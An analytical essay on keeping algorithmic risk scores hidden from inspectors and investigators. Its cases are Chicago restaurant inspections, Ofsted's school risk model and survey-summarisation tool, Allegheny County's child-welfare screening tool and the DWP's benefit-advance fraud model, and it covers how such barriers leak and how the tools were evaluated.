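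Hit rates before and after the model's launch are also hard to compare. Kannan and colleagues expected that if the model led inspectors to violations sooner, inspections prompted by complaints would find fewer. Instead, hit rates rose after 2015 in both routine and complaint inspections. City staff said the rise could be due to changes made to the inspection programme after feedback from the state health department. *Continuous Risk-Based Scheduling for Food Safety Inspection* (2026), which proposes using customer reviews to update the inspection queue, also cites staff turnover as a reason the gains cannot be credited to the model.

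Chicago eventually inspects every restaurant, so it has findings even for those with low scores. Kannan and colleagues think this lowers the risk of a feedback loop, although one could still arise if the schedule reveals scores to inspectors.

### What random inspections add

If a regulator chooses some sites at random, the model doesn't affect which of those sites enter the data. In *Towards an Assessment Framework for Inspection Strategies*, a master's thesis at TU Delft, Ayaydın (2023) examined how to combine random and risk-based visits after the Dutch food safety authority raised the question. Risk-based visits catch more violations per visit, and EU law has required member states to use them since 2004. Random visits show how common violations are across the sector, whether they are becoming rarer, and what the risk-based visits miss.

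One inspection official told Ayaydın that publishing risk-based results can make an industry look more dangerous than it is. Another said their inspectorate raises a business's risk ranking when the business has gone a long time without a visit. That prevents the regulator from forgetting a business entirely, but neither these visits nor visits to whichever businesses happen to be nearby are a random sample.

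The main way to combine the two approaches is stratified random sampling, in which the regulator divides sites into risk categories and picks at random within each. Suppose there are 1,000 high-risk and 9,000 low-risk businesses. Inspectors visit 400 high-risk businesses and record violations at 30 per cent of them, and visit 200 low-risk businesses and record violations at 10 per cent. The raw hit rate is 23 per cent, but weighting each category by its share of all businesses gives 12 per cent.

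The 200 low-risk visits find 20 violations, whereas 200 extra high-risk visits would probably have found 60. The 10 per cent violation rate from the low-risk visits is also only a rough estimate, since chance alone could move it by about 4 percentage points either way. Ayaydın concludes that no single ratio of random to risk-based visits suits every regulator. *Beyond Ads* (2021), which discusses how agencies might choose facilities to inspect for pollution, describes a similar trade-off between acting on known risks and learning about the rest. A regulator that never learns about the rest will find it hard to tell when its model has gone wrong.

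The barrier is still needed when the regulator selects some sites at random. If inspectors in the street-number example knew which visits were random, they would search those restaurants less thoroughly and record violations at 16 per cent of them, against 24 per cent of the flagged ones, so the useless model would still appear to work. Inspectors need to do the same check at every site without knowing how the regulator chose it, as in the UK's checks on benefit advances. A regulator that prefers to show scores could still hide them on a random share of its visits and use only the findings from those visits to test and retrain the model.

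## School inspection in England: scores kept with the schedulers

For several years Ofsted told schools that its inspectors could not see the risk scores it used to plan visits. It also published notes on what went into the scores and who reviewed them, so readers can look for ways the scores could still have reached inspectors. None of those notes describes a test of whether this information barrier worked.

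### How Ofsted scored schools

Ofsted used to give each school an overall grade of outstanding, good, requires improvement or inadequate. It applied fixed thresholds to the performance data of good and outstanding schools to find those that might have got worse. The education magazine Tes reported in *Ofsted to use artificial-intelligence algorithm* (2018) that Ofsted replaced the thresholds with supervised machine learning in the summer term of 2018. In supervised machine learning, a program learns from past cases with known outcomes.

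Ofsted's *Risk assessment methodology* (2019) describes how analysts trained the program. They labelled each inspection result from the 2017/18 school year "good or better" or "less than good", then matched the labels with data available at the time of the inspection: pupils' progress and attainment, the school workforce census, and responses to Parent View, Ofsted's questionnaire for parents. The program then searched for the combination of data that best fitted the labels.

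Predictions varied slightly with the choice of training data, so the analysts fitted many models to slightly different sets. They combined the models to give a probability, between 0 and 1, that the next inspection would find the school less than good. Ofsted called this the raw risk score. The note does not explain how the analysts combined the models. If they simply counted votes, a score of 0.7 would mean that 70 per cent of the models predicted "less than good". The actual chance could differ from 70 per cent, because models trained on nearly the same data can all make the same mistake.

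The notes give no accuracy figure either. The blogger Ross Morrison McGill writes in *How Do Ofsted Select A School For Inspection?* that Ofsted told him its risk assessment was 67 per cent accurate in predicting which schools were at risk of decline. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing how it was calculated. If it is the share of all predictions that were correct, the model could have done worse than predicting that every school would keep its grade, which would be right 80 per cent of the time if four in five schools did so. But if 67 per cent of the schools the model flagged went on to decline, the model was very good.

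The score was the first of two stages. In the second, senior inspectors in each region, known as Senior His (then Her) Majesty's Inspectors, or Senior HMI, reviewed the potential inspections at their desks. They considered parents' complaints, statutory warning notices and the results of any visits since the last routine inspection. Then they decided which type of inspection, if any, the school should have.

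Ofsted later narrowed its use of the model. The November 2021 version of *Risk assessment methodology for good state-funded schools* covers only primary and secondary schools rated good, and the score helps to decide whether each gets a graded or an ungraded inspection. The model was now a series of decision trees, which sort schools by applying one test after another to their data. The pandemic had interrupted routine inspections, so the most recent full year of inspection results to train the model on was 2018/19, and Ofsted was scoring schools after the lockdowns using patterns from before them.

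By July 2023, Ofsted had added complaints to the model's inputs and restored Parent View responses, which the 2021 note does not list. Senior HMI still considered complaints at the second stage, so the same complaint could raise a school's score and then count against the school again in the review. This is a form of the double counting described earlier.

### What Ofsted told schools

The words "machine learning algorithm" alarmed some teachers. Sean Harford, then Ofsted's national director of education, replied in a blog that risk assessment had changed very little and had "never been used to pre-judge inspection grades", according to Tes' *Computers ‘not making decisions’ on Ofsted inspections* (2018). He added that Senior HMI would thoroughly review the selection of schools, and that experienced inspectors would carry out the visits. Such a review can protect a school from being selected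 by mistake, but it doesn't keep the score from influencing the visit, and it gives more inspectors a reason to read the score.

The methodology notes of 2018 and 2019 set out the barrier, stating that inspectors "do not have access to the risk assessments when inspecting schools". Taken literally, this wording covers only the time of the inspection, so it would not rule out an inspector having seen the score a month earlier.

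By November 2021 Ofsted had removed the sentence from the note but kept the statement that the scores "do not impact or influence inspection judgements". This was probably an editorial cut rather than a change of practice, because the promise about access still appears in FE News' copy of the note's landing page, *Risk assessment methodology for good state-funded schools*. Ofsted also kept the promise on the equivalent page for further education after an update in October 2022.

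Schools still get a different assurance from each statement. Ofsted could prove the first by showing who had opened the file of scores, but to prove the second it would have to compare grades from inspectors who knew the scores with grades from inspectors who did not.

### How an inspector could infer the score

The type of inspection partly revealed the score. In both the 2021 and 2023 notes, schools at greater risk of decline were more likely to get a graded inspection, and every inspector knew which type she was carrying out.

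Suppose Ofsted is about to inspect 1,000 good schools, of which 200 have high risk scores. It gives graded inspections to 160 of those 200 and to 240 of the other 800. An inspector on a graded inspection has a 40 per cent chance of being at a school with a high risk score (160 out of 400), and an inspector on an ungraded one has a chance of about 7 per cent (40 out of 600). If the type of inspection did not depend on the score, both chances would be 20 per cent.

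Ofsted's notes do not give the real proportions, so the size of this leak is unknown. Some schools also got a graded inspection because an earlier visit suggested that they might now be outstanding, which would have weakened the signal. Neither type of inspection was rare. By August 2024, according to Ofsted's *Main findings*, 49 per cent of schools had had a graded inspection under the framework then in force, and another 37 per cent had had only an ungraded one.

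The type of inspection also affected what inspectors could record. An ungraded inspection normally did not change the school's grade unless the inspectors had serious concerns. Suppose 20 per cent of schools have declined at every level of risk score, and that graded inspections record every decline while ungraded ones record half. With the proportions above, inspectors would record a decline at 18 per cent of high-scoring schools and 13 per cent of the others. The model would appear to work although its scores were useless, even if no inspector knew the score. Ofsted could have avoided this by training and testing the model only on graded inspections, but it does not explain in its notes how it treated the ungraded ones.

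The claim that the scores had no influence on judgements is also hard to accept, because a score helped decide whether inspectors would award grades at all.

Inspectors had access to much of the data behind the score. In reply to McGill's freedom of information request in 2019, Ofsted listed the model's three inputs and said that the data in its risk assessment were publicly available. An inspector who noticed poor results and unhappy parents could guess that the score was high, but could not have calculated it, because the notes do not give the weight of each input.

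Inspectors might know a lot about a school before Ofsted selected it. Under Ofsted's *Job specification His Majesty's Inspector (HMI), Schools*, each HMI has a caseload of schools and other providers to understand through data analysis, and reports concerns about individual schools to a Senior HMI. Senior HMI took "significant concerns" into account when choosing inspections. So an inspector could in principle be sent to a school because of her own earlier warning, and withholding the risk score would not hide that from her.

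### Could the people who saw the scores inspect?

HMI report to a Senior HMI, so a Senior HMI who had reviewed a school's score might also manage the inspector who graded the school. A Senior HMI may attend an inspection or monitor it remotely to check its quality, according to Ofsted's *Inspection information for state-funded schools*. These arrangements apply from September 2026, and practice may have been different when the model was in use.

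No published source appears to settle whether a Senior HMI who had seen a school's score could also lead its inspection. In its April 2026 profiles of inspectors, Ofsted says that current HMI, and contracted inspectors with recent experience as HMI, lead inspections. It lists several Senior HMI for schools but does not say whether they lead inspections. One Senior HMI in children's social care occasionally joins inspections as a team member.

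Senior staff also took part when Ofsted introduced a new inspection framework in November 2025. Ofsted announced that only its most experienced inspectors would lead the first inspections, and *Our renewed inspection framework* (2025) lists Senior HMI and regional directors among those who would support them. Selecting schools and inspecting them are therefore closely connected jobs, and a secure barrier would need a rule that nobody may inspect, supervise or check the inspection of a school whose score they have reviewed. The methodology notes contain no such rule.

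### What changed in November 2025

By then, inspectors had already stopped giving the overall judgement that the model had learned to predict. Ofsted's *Methodology* for its inspection statistics records that graded inspections stopped including one in September 2024.

The new arrangements in Ofsted's *Inspection information for state-funded schools* (2025) took effect on 10 November 2025 and also removed the model's main use. Ungraded inspections ended, and every inspection except monitoring visits became a full, graded one, according to *Need-to-know* from the school support service The Key. In April 2024, Ofsted (2024) had called the choice between graded and ungraded inspections its most notable use of AI. It has since withdrawn the methodology note as out of date and refers readers to the documents for the new framework.

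It is unclear whether a risk model still guides the order of inspections. Ofsted now inspects most schools about once every four years, within a legal limit of five school years. Schools with certain weaker past results get their first full inspection about two and a half years after their last report. An inspector could infer a weak result from that interval, but this reveals nothing secret because she can read the result in the previous report.

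The published timetable doesn't mention a model, but it is compatible with using one. Ofsted inspects schools "about once every four years", which lets it choose which schools go first, and it can inspect any school at any time if it has concerns. In February 2026 it still had a deputy director for "Selection, Risk Assessment, Forecasting". If Ofsted still uses a model, the promise that inspectors can't see its scores now appears only in withdrawn documents.

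Inspectors do openly use a different model. From September 2026 they consider how pupils' attainment and progress compare with those at similar schools, according to Ofsted's *Inspection materials updated ahead of September 2026*. The Key's *Need-to-know* (2026) describes a new data model for comparing attainment. Schools Week reports that the model compares each school with 50 others and has caused concern because it omits location. The model doesn't predict a grade, so it is not a risk score. But a school that ranks 48th out of 51 may well look weak to an inspector before she arrives, and if location explains part of the gap, the comparison will mislead her.

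### The rule on complaints

Ofsted lets inspectors see complaints but restricts how they use them. Its *School inspection operating guide for inspectors*, for use from September 2026, lists what inspectors should read before a visit, including the previous inspection report, a summary of the school's data, complaints to Ofsted, warning notices, Parent View responses and recent press coverage. Several of these were inputs to the old model or part of the Senior HMI's review.

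An inspector may not investigate an individual complaint or use it as evidence for a grade. She may use the wider issue it raises to plan her visit, and evidence she then finds herself can count towards the grade. If parents have complained about bullying, for instance, she can talk to more pupils about behaviour and base her grade on what they tell her.

It makes sense to treat complaints differently from scores, because an inspector can work out which questions to ask from a complaint about bullying but not from a score of 0.7 for the whole school. She would lose little guidance if the score were hidden, but without the complaint she might never ask about bullying.

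However, the rule leaves the search open to influence. Suppose one pupil in ten at each of two schools has experienced bullying and would mention it if asked. An inspector who talks to five pupils has a 41 per cent chance of hearing about it, and one who talks to twenty has an 88 per cent chance. If only one of the schools has had complaints, and they lead its inspector to talk to twenty pupils instead of five, that school is more likely to get the worse grade for the same amount of bullying, even though its inspector followed the rule throughout.

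Recording how many pupils the inspector spoke to would limit the damage. The guide partly addresses this by requiring inspectors to explain in their records how they weighed the evidence and why they focused on particular activities, so a reviewer can at least see that a complaint led to the extra conversations.

The rule also relies on the inspector, when she decides the grade, to disregard a complaint she remembers. The judges in the sentencing experiment failed at something similar. The guide is also not entirely consistent, because its instructions on safeguarding, the protection of pupils from harm, tell inspectors to consider people's views "using surveys, complaints or local intelligence". The guide may allow this because inspectors record safeguarding as "met" or "not met" rather than on the five-point grading scale.

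The guide places no comparable restriction on the school's self-assessment. In a planning call before the visit, school leaders say where they think the school sits on the five-point scale in each area. At the end of the first day, the inspector may provisionally settle on a grade for an area and stop gathering direct evidence there if the evidence securely fits that grade and the leaders agree. According to the guide, this is expected mainly where the evidence so far matches the leaders' own assessment.

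This is much like the influence that a barrier is meant to prevent. The inspector hears a grade from people with an interest in the result, and can stop looking sooner if her first findings agree with it. As safeguards, inspectors have to test the leaders' claims against evidence and start from the same "expected standard" at every school. But a school that overrates itself could still benefit, because an inspector who stops early has less time to find contrary evidence.

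### A language model for survey responses

Ofsted is also developing a tool that would give inspectors AI-generated summaries of survey comments during an inspection. According to Ofsted's *Survey Summarisation Tool*, an official record from July 2026, an inspector uploads parents' free-text comments from Parent View or learners' comments from a further education survey. OpenAI's language model GPT-5 mini then summarises them, identifies themes and how common each one is, and picks out possible safeguarding concerns. The inspector reviews and edits the text and can save parts of it as evidence for the inspection judgements.

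Inspectors currently skim the comments on the first day and often study them properly outside working hours. Ofsted hopes the tool will spare them some of this work and direct them sooner to the issues that matter to parents. Unlike the old risk score, the tool's output is meant to influence where inspectors look.

| Information | Who can see it | May it guide the search? | May it support a grade? |
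|---|---|---|---|
| Risk score, under the 2019 note | Senior HMI reviewing the selection | No | No |
| Complaints, from September 2026 | Inspectors | Yes | No |
| Survey summary, in the pilot | Quality assurance inspectors | No | No |
| Survey summary, in planned use | Inspectors | Yes | Yes, after an inspector has reviewed it |

Ofsted recognises that the tool might omit an important comment, and that an inspector might then give the matter less weight because she trusts the AI's selection. This automation bias would be most serious for safeguarding. One parent's account of a dangerous incident can matter more than a hundred comments about homework, but a tool that looks for common themes could easily miss it. A separate check for safeguarding concerns reduces that risk only if it catches nearly all of them, and the record doesn't include a figure for how many it misses.

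Ten inspectors first tested the functions on 800 invented comments. Ofsted then used real responses from completed inspections, first from six surveys with 24 to 143 comments each and later from twelve with 47 to 316. Early checks for social bias found no negative targeting of particular groups, but the themes did not always reflect the diversity of the comments. Ofsted reports that the themes improved after it changed the prompts.

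Ofsted planned the next phase, a pilot using 20 to 30 surveys from live inspections, for summer 2026. Under the pilot's information barrier, lead and team inspectors get neither the tool nor its output, and the lead inspector reads every comment as before. A separate quality assurance inspector runs the tool only after reading the comments, a form of delayed disclosure.

This design lets Ofsted compare the summary with a reading that the summary has not influenced. Like a hospital's silent trial, it can't show how a lead inspector would behave after seeing the summary. To learn that, Ofsted would have to show the summary to a random selection of lead inspectors, then compare what they investigate and which concerns they miss with the results from inspectors who didn't see it.

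Ofsted promises that an inspector will still read every response once the tool is in regular use, but the record does not specify whether she must do so before seeing the summary. An inspector who has just read in the summary that parents are mostly happy with behaviour may skim the comments. An inspector who reads the comments first, as the quality assurance inspector does in the pilot, can notice what the tool left out, but she saves much less time.

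## Child protection in Allegheny County: scores kept to call screening

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used a risk score since August 2016 to help decide which reports of possible child neglect to investigate. Hotline staff see the score, but the investigators who visit families do not. Ofsted's promise about its scores served mainly to reassure schools, but evaluators in Allegheny County have used the information barrier as part of their evidence that the tool works. Their conclusions therefore depend on whether investigators were actually kept from seeing the scores.

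### How the tool scores a family

Pennsylvania law requires the county to investigate every report of abuse. Hotline staff decide whether to investigate other reports, which mostly concern neglect, including truancy and parents' drug use. In 2017, 11,751 of the 15,768 reports the county received were neglect reports of this kind, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019).

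Before 2016, call screeners could look up a family's records but had little guidance on how to weigh them. They closed 27 per cent of the highest-risk reports without an investigation and investigated 48 per cent of the lowest-risk ones, according to an older version of the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* page. These figures are evidence of poor judgement only if the model rated the reports' risk correctly.

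The Allegheny Family Screening Tool estimates the chance that a court will order a child's removal from home within two years if the county investigates. Its inputs include earlier child-welfare reports and jail, juvenile probation and birth records. The first version also predicted whether someone would report the child again if the county did not investigate. The county dropped that prediction in November 2018 because it was less closely related to serious abuse and neglect.

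The score, from 1 (lowest) to 20 (highest), shows where a child falls when cases are ranked by predicted risk and split into twenty equal groups. A score of 20 means that a child's predicted risk is among the highest, not that removal is nearly certain. The second version ranks a child whom a court later removed above one who stayed at home about 76 per cent of the time. Screeners see only the highest score of any child in the household.

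For the riskiest households, the software replaces even that number with a "high-risk protocol" label. In April 2024 this applied if the score was 18 or more and at least one child was under 16. The software then selects an investigation by default. It defaults to no investigation when the score is 12 or less and every child is at least 7.

The county's older page says that allegations with the highest scores "must be investigated", but supervisors can override the default. Under the tool's first version, supervisors sent only 61 per cent of the "mandatory" reports for investigation. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) reports that screeners did not simply follow the scores when a technical fault made some of them wrong.

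### Who may see the score

According to the county's 2019 *Frequently-Asked Questions*, only call screeners and their supervisors have access to the score. Investigators cannot open it once a report reaches them, and the courts do not have it. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Allegheny County DHS using algorithm to assist in child welfare screening* (2017) reported that the county withheld the score from investigators "so as not to bias them". This is the reporter's wording, which she did not attribute to an official. The FAQ gives a related reason, listing careful control of access among the county's ways to avoid stigmatising families.

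The two groups of staff also have little chance to talk, because screeners work in a central office and investigators in regional ones, according to a 2023 draft of a study by Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan on the tool's effect on racial disparities. This arrangement is better than Ofsted's, in which a senior inspector who had reviewed a school's score might manage the person who graded the school.

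In 2019 the county considered relaxing the rule because it thought too many high-risk families were still not getting services after an investigation, or were getting the wrong priority. One option was to show scores to investigative supervisors so that they could ensure "due diligence" on high-risk cases. Another was to show scores to the manager who decides how quickly to respond and whom to send.

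Either change might have helped some children, but it would have weakened the barrier. For example, if supervisors asked for second visits only when the score was high, investigators could learn to infer a high score from the request.

The county appears to have kept the rule for at least five more years. In *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), the Allegheny County Department of Human Services states that neither the assigned investigator "nor any caseworker ever sees the AFST score". This sentence doesn't mention the supervisors and managers covered by the 2019 proposals. On its older web page, the county stated more broadly that the score "is not shared beyond call screening". The current *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* page has no rule on access. As with Ofsted's missing sentence, the omission may only be an editorial cut.

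### What the first evaluation could conclude

The county paid Stanford University to evaluate the tool, but decided against a randomised trial, mainly for practical reasons. *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019) instead compared neglect reports from before and after the tool was introduced. The earlier group, from January 2015 to July 2016, had about 31,000 children, and the later group, from December 2016 to May 2018, had about 34,000. The comparison left out the first four months of use, when the tool could score a family only if the county already had a record of one of the children.

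One measure of accuracy was the share of investigated children who turned out to need further help. A child counted if the investigator opened a case for services, or if the investigator opened no case but someone reported the child again within 60 days. This share rose by a statistically significant amount after the county introduced the tool, but part of the gain faded over time, and faster for Black children.

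The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) says that investigators and their supervisors were "blind to the score". It therefore rules out the possibility that the rise came only from investigators searching harder or fearing blame because they knew the scores, and concludes that the families under investigation had really changed.

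The county's raw figures show how the share of investigations that led to services varied with the score:

| First version of the tool, December 2016 to November 2018 | Neglect reports investigated | Investigations that led to services |
|---|---|---|
| No score | 23% | 29% |
| Low | 31% | 35% |
| Medium | 42% | 37% |
| High | 47% | 41% |
| "Mandatory" | 61% | 45% |
| All | 41.4% | 39.1% |
| All, December 2014 to November 2015 (before the tool) | 45.5% | 34.3% |

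If the barrier held, investigators found more need in high-scoring families without knowing the families' scores. The difference between 45 and 35 per cent is modest, but it probably understates how well the score predicts need. Screeners investigated fewer than a third of the low-scoring reports, presumably those in which the caller had described something alarming. Low-scoring families in general may have needed much less help than the low-scoring families who were investigated.

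The last two rows also show that the improvement came mostly from fewer investigations that led to no services. Of every 1,000 neglect reports before the tool, the county investigated 455 and accepted 156 for services. Afterwards, it investigated 414 and accepted 162. That is 47 fewer investigations that led to no services, and 6 more that did. Sparing families an intrusive visit would still be useful, but it is different from finding many more children in need. These raw figures also do not account for the trends for which Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince adjusted, including a fall in the investigation rate that had begun before the tool arrived.

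Keeping the scores from investigators rules out only one explanation for their opening more cases, that seeing the scores swayed them. They could also have opened more because services had more places, or because managers had become more cautious about every family. The county changed other policies when it introduced the tool. It limited automatic preliminary home visits to households of children under 4, rather than under 7, and gave screeners a larger role in recommending which reports to investigate. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince therefore attribute several of their results to the tool "and associated policies".

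### What happened when evaluators added a comparison group

Researchers can check for such changes using abuse reports, because the county investigates all of them whatever the score. If case openings change by the same amount for abuse and neglect reports, the cause is probably something other than the tool.

Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince used this comparison in their second evaluation, which the county summarised in September 2023. They compared about 20,000 children reported between October 2019 and March 2021 with the earlier group, reported before the tool was in use. This time, the share of investigated neglect reports that led to an open case fell by 20 per cent, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]*. The share for abuse reports fell by 18.4 per cent.

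So the rate at which investigators opened cases could change by almost a fifth for reasons unrelated to the tool. This weakens the first evaluation's argument even if no investigator saw the scores, because a similar change in the opposite direction could have caused the earlier rise. The county now calls the tool's effect on case openings "inconclusive".

Some of the second evaluation's other results favour the tool. The county investigated high-risk reports substantially more often and low-risk ones less often. Removals from home after an investigation fell for both neglect and abuse reports, but only the larger fall, for neglect, was statistically significant. The summary doesn't report whether the two falls differed significantly. The period also included the first year of the pandemic, when much besides the tool had changed.

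### The study of racial disparities

About 13.5 per cent of the county's residents are Black, but more than half of its neglect and abuse reports involve a Black child. In *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) asked whether the tool widened or narrowed the racial gap in what happened after a report. Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein helped build the tool under contract to the county, but the county did not commission this study.

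Before the county introduced the tool, screeners were 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a neglect report if it involved a Black child. Rittenhouse and colleagues calculated the scores these older reports would have received and found a gap of 6 points among reports with the same score. Comparing the gaps before and after the tool's introduction, they estimate that it reduced the overall gap by 3.3 points and the gap at a given score by 3.1.

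They also found that the gap in removals from home within three months shrank by about 1.7 points, or 48 per cent. The result was similar when they used abuse reports as a comparison group. In 2024 the county was still citing the 73 per cent reduction reported in an earlier version of the study, which looked at investigated reports. It also says the second Stanford evaluation found that the removal gap closed completely, but the county's 2023 summary doesn't mark that result as statistically significant.

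The barrier matters to this study because screeners don't decide on removals. Rittenhouse and colleagues reason in their draft that if investigators and caseworkers never see the score, the tool can affect removals only by changing which families the county investigates. They report that the removal rate among investigated Black families fell by 1.9 points, but this could still have several explanations. The tool may have led the county to some families earlier, when services at home could still help. Or it may have sent investigators to Black families who had little short-term risk and whom screeners would otherwise have left alone. The rate would then have fallen because more of the investigations were unnecessary.

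The published version provides evidence against this less favourable explanation. Rittenhouse and colleagues used later removals from home to measure error, and found that unnecessary investigations and missed cases both became less common for Black and White children. The racial gap changed mostly among high-risk reports, so the default to investigate may have mattered more than the score itself.

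### Could an investigator work out the score?

Investigators can infer little about a family's score from being sent to it. Under the first version, the county investigated 61 per cent of "mandatory" reports and 41.4 per cent of all neglect reports, so "mandatory" reports were about 1.5 times as common among investigated reports as among all reports. If one report in ten were "mandatory", about 15 per cent of investigated reports would be "mandatory".

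An investigator can infer more about the score from the allegation. The county explains that screeners often override the default because the children are older and the allegation doesn't sound like abuse or neglect, although the family has a long history with the agency. An investigator sent to such a family may wonder why. Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 reports with a mild allegation have a top score, and that the county investigates half of those but only a tenth of the other 800. It would investigate 100 top-scoring families and 80 others. An investigator who guessed that a family with a mild allegation had a top score would then be right 56 per cent of the time.

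It is unclear whether the report she receives also records any use of the high-risk protocol. Supervisors have to justify an override in writing, but an override normally closes the report, so she would seldom see the justification. A note that the default had applied would reveal more, because she could infer from it that the score was at least 18.

The family's file also leaks information about the score, as files did in Chicago and at Ofsted. The tool uses only information that screeners can look up themselves, such as past reports and foster care placements. An investigator who reads the same history can therefore tell that the score is probably high, but not whether it is 16 or 20.

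A screener who has seen the score might also describe the family in more worrying terms when she passes the report on. Screeners enter the details of the allegation, risk and safety before they run the tool, which limits this effect. In a survey during the tool's first year, more than 60 per cent of screeners said they rarely or never searched the records again after a high score.

It is also unclear whether anyone has checked that investigators stayed unaware of the scores. The county says in its FAQ that it has applied the access rule successfully, but it describes no review of who opened the scores and no survey of what investigators knew. It also describes how another rule broke down without the county noticing at first. In late 2017, overworked screeners began sorting calls by apparent seriousness before running the tool, and some reports in the "not serious" pile turned out a week or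 two later to have high scores. The county had no monitoring at the time and says it was "lucky to catch the issue at all". It has since begun to monitor that step.

A log of who opened each score would reveal direct breaches. To test whether investigators were inferring the scores, the county could ask them before a visit to guess whether the family was under the high-risk protocol. If their guesses were much more accurate than the allegation and file could explain, they would be getting information about the score from another source.

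The Rittenhouse draft offers an indirect test, though it was written for another purpose. If investigators had learned and reacted to the scores, removals should have risen most among the highest-scoring families. Removal rates among investigated families generally rose after 2016, except in that group. This is mildly reassuring, but the default had also brought less severe high-scoring cases into the group, which would lower its removal rate and could hide some anchoring.

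### The American Civil Liberties Union's objections

*The Devil is in the Details* (Gerchick, Jegede and colleagues, 2023) examines how the tool's design affects different families. Researchers from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a US civil rights organisation, and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group applied it to reports from 2010 to 2014, before the county used it. The tool would have labelled about 33 per cent of Black households "high risk", compared with 20 per cent of other households.

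One cause, in their analysis, is that screeners see only the highest score in a household. If each child had a 15 per cent chance of scoring 18 or more, and siblings' scores were independent, a household with two children would have a 28 per cent chance of reaching that level. Siblings share much of their data, so the real increase would be smaller, but larger households would still tend to get higher scores.

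Gerchick and colleagues also object to the data. The juvenile probation records over-represent Black children, and the behavioural health records cover people who use public services but not those who pay for private care. Someone's past stay in the county jail can count against a family indefinitely. The researchers found that other designs could have reduced the racial disparity with no meaningful loss of accuracy.

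They asked the county and the tool's designers to comment on their paper, and say they received no response. The county has answered similar criticism in general terms. It leaves race out of the model because including it didn't improve accuracy, but acknowledges that other inputs correlate with race. The second version also dropped public benefits data and most behavioural health records, though the county did this because the data had changed or were unstable. In its 2024 research summary, the county argues that the tool is reducing racial disparities, citing the Stanford and Rittenhouse studies and a randomised trial of a similar tool in Colorado.

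These positions are compatible. Rittenhouse and colleagues compare screeners who had the tool with screeners who did not, while Gerchick and colleagues compare the tool with other ways of building it. The county could have narrowed the gap with this tool even if a different design would have narrowed it more.

An information barrier can help with one of the ACLU's concerns, that people will treat a family's score as a hard truth because it comes from an equation. An investigator or judge who doesn't know the score can't defer to it. But the barrier takes effect only after the county has decided whom to investigate. Suppose the county investigated exactly the households that Gerchick and colleagues found would be labelled high-risk, and that investigators who hadn't seen the scores opened cases for 40 per cent of them regardless of race. Out of every 1,000 reported households in each group,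 132 Black households and 80 other households would have an open case. The difference would come entirely from the county's choice of whom to investigate. Later versions of the model could then learn from those records, as in the feedback loop described earlier.

The barrier also can't meet the demand for openness. Gerchick and colleagues complain that families can't find out what the tool predicted about them or challenge errors in the data. If the county told a family its score during the investigation, the parents or their lawyer might mention it to the investigator. The county could avoid this by disclosing the score after the investigator has recorded her findings, but by then the family could no longer use it to contest the decision to investigate.

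## UK benefit advances: unmarked referrals mixed with control cases

Allegheny County's investigators don't see a family's score, but they know that a screener or supervisor chose the family for investigation. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) also tries to limit what reviewers can infer from being sent a case. It uses a model to decide which requests for benefit advances its staff should check for fraud, and mixes in some requests the model rated low-risk. The reviewers get no score, and DWP does not tell them that a model sent the case.

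People who claim Universal Credit, the UK's main working-age benefit, can wait up to six weeks for their first payment. While they wait, they can borrow up to the amount of that payment as an advance, which DWP deducts from later payments. In 2024–25, DWP paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) cites a National Audit Office estimate that, once DWP had let people apply online, there were 100,000 suspected false claims in about 18 months, worth between £98 million and £147 million.

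### How the two parts work together

DWP's own staff built the model and trained it on past requests for advances. It went live in May 2022, according to Currie and Spring's *Algorithmic Accountability in the UK* (2025), a study of 51 freedom of information requests. Before DWP pays a request, the model estimates the probability that it is fraudulent. If neither the model nor another fraud control flags the request, DWP typically pays the same day. A flagged case goes to a reviewer, who reads the available information, asks the claimant for more if necessary, and approves or declines the advance.

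DWP describes its barrier in a fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), and in almost the same words in a transparency record of the same title. The referral contains no risk rating and does not reveal that the model generated it. Some referrals are control cases, which DWP picks at random from requests the model rated as low-risk.

Hiding the rating and mixing in control cases would each achieve little alone. If DWP referred only high-risk requests, reviewers could infer the rating from the referral. Adding control cases would not conceal the rating if it were still shown on the screen.

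DWP says the control cases guard against confirmation bias and help it monitor how much fraud the model misses, much as random inspections can correct a model's training data. The practice seems to date from the model's early days. Currie and Spring found that DWP, in answers to requests made in 2022 and 2023, said it was sending random cases to caseworkers without their knowledge.

### What a referral reveals by itself

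A reviewer who doesn't know whether a case was flagged still knows that DWP referred it. Suppose that 30 per cent of flagged cases and 10 per cent of control cases are fraudulent, and that a fifth of referrals are control cases. If she knows only that the case was referred, she should put the chance of fraud at 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 10 = 26 per cent. Learning that it was flagged would raise this only to 30 per cent, so knowing about the referral already gives her most of the information she would get from the flag.

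| Control cases as a share of referrals | Control cases per 100 flagged cases | Chance of fraud in a referred case |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 30% |
| One fifth | 25 | 26% |
| Half | 100 | 20% |
| Three quarters | 300 | 15% |

To lower a reviewer's expectation of fraud to 15 per cent, DWP would have to refer three control cases for every flagged one. Each percentage in the last column is also the number of frauds reviewers would find per 100 reviews. They would find 30 with no control cases, 26 if a fifth of the cases were controls, and 15 if three quarters were. A regulator therefore can't use control cases to lower its reviewers' general suspicion without reducing the frauds they find per review by the same proportion.

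Control cases stop reviewers from treating flagged cases differently, as long as nothing in the file reveals which cases were flagged. A reviewer who expects 26 per cent fraud may be too suspicious, but she will be equally suspicious of flagged and control cases. Honest claimants gain little from this equal treatment if she is too strict with all of them.

Keeping the mix secret probably wouldn't help for long, because a reviewer who handles dozens of referrals a week will notice how many she declines. DWP has not published the real share of control cases, and it withholds the scale of the model's use from its transparency record.

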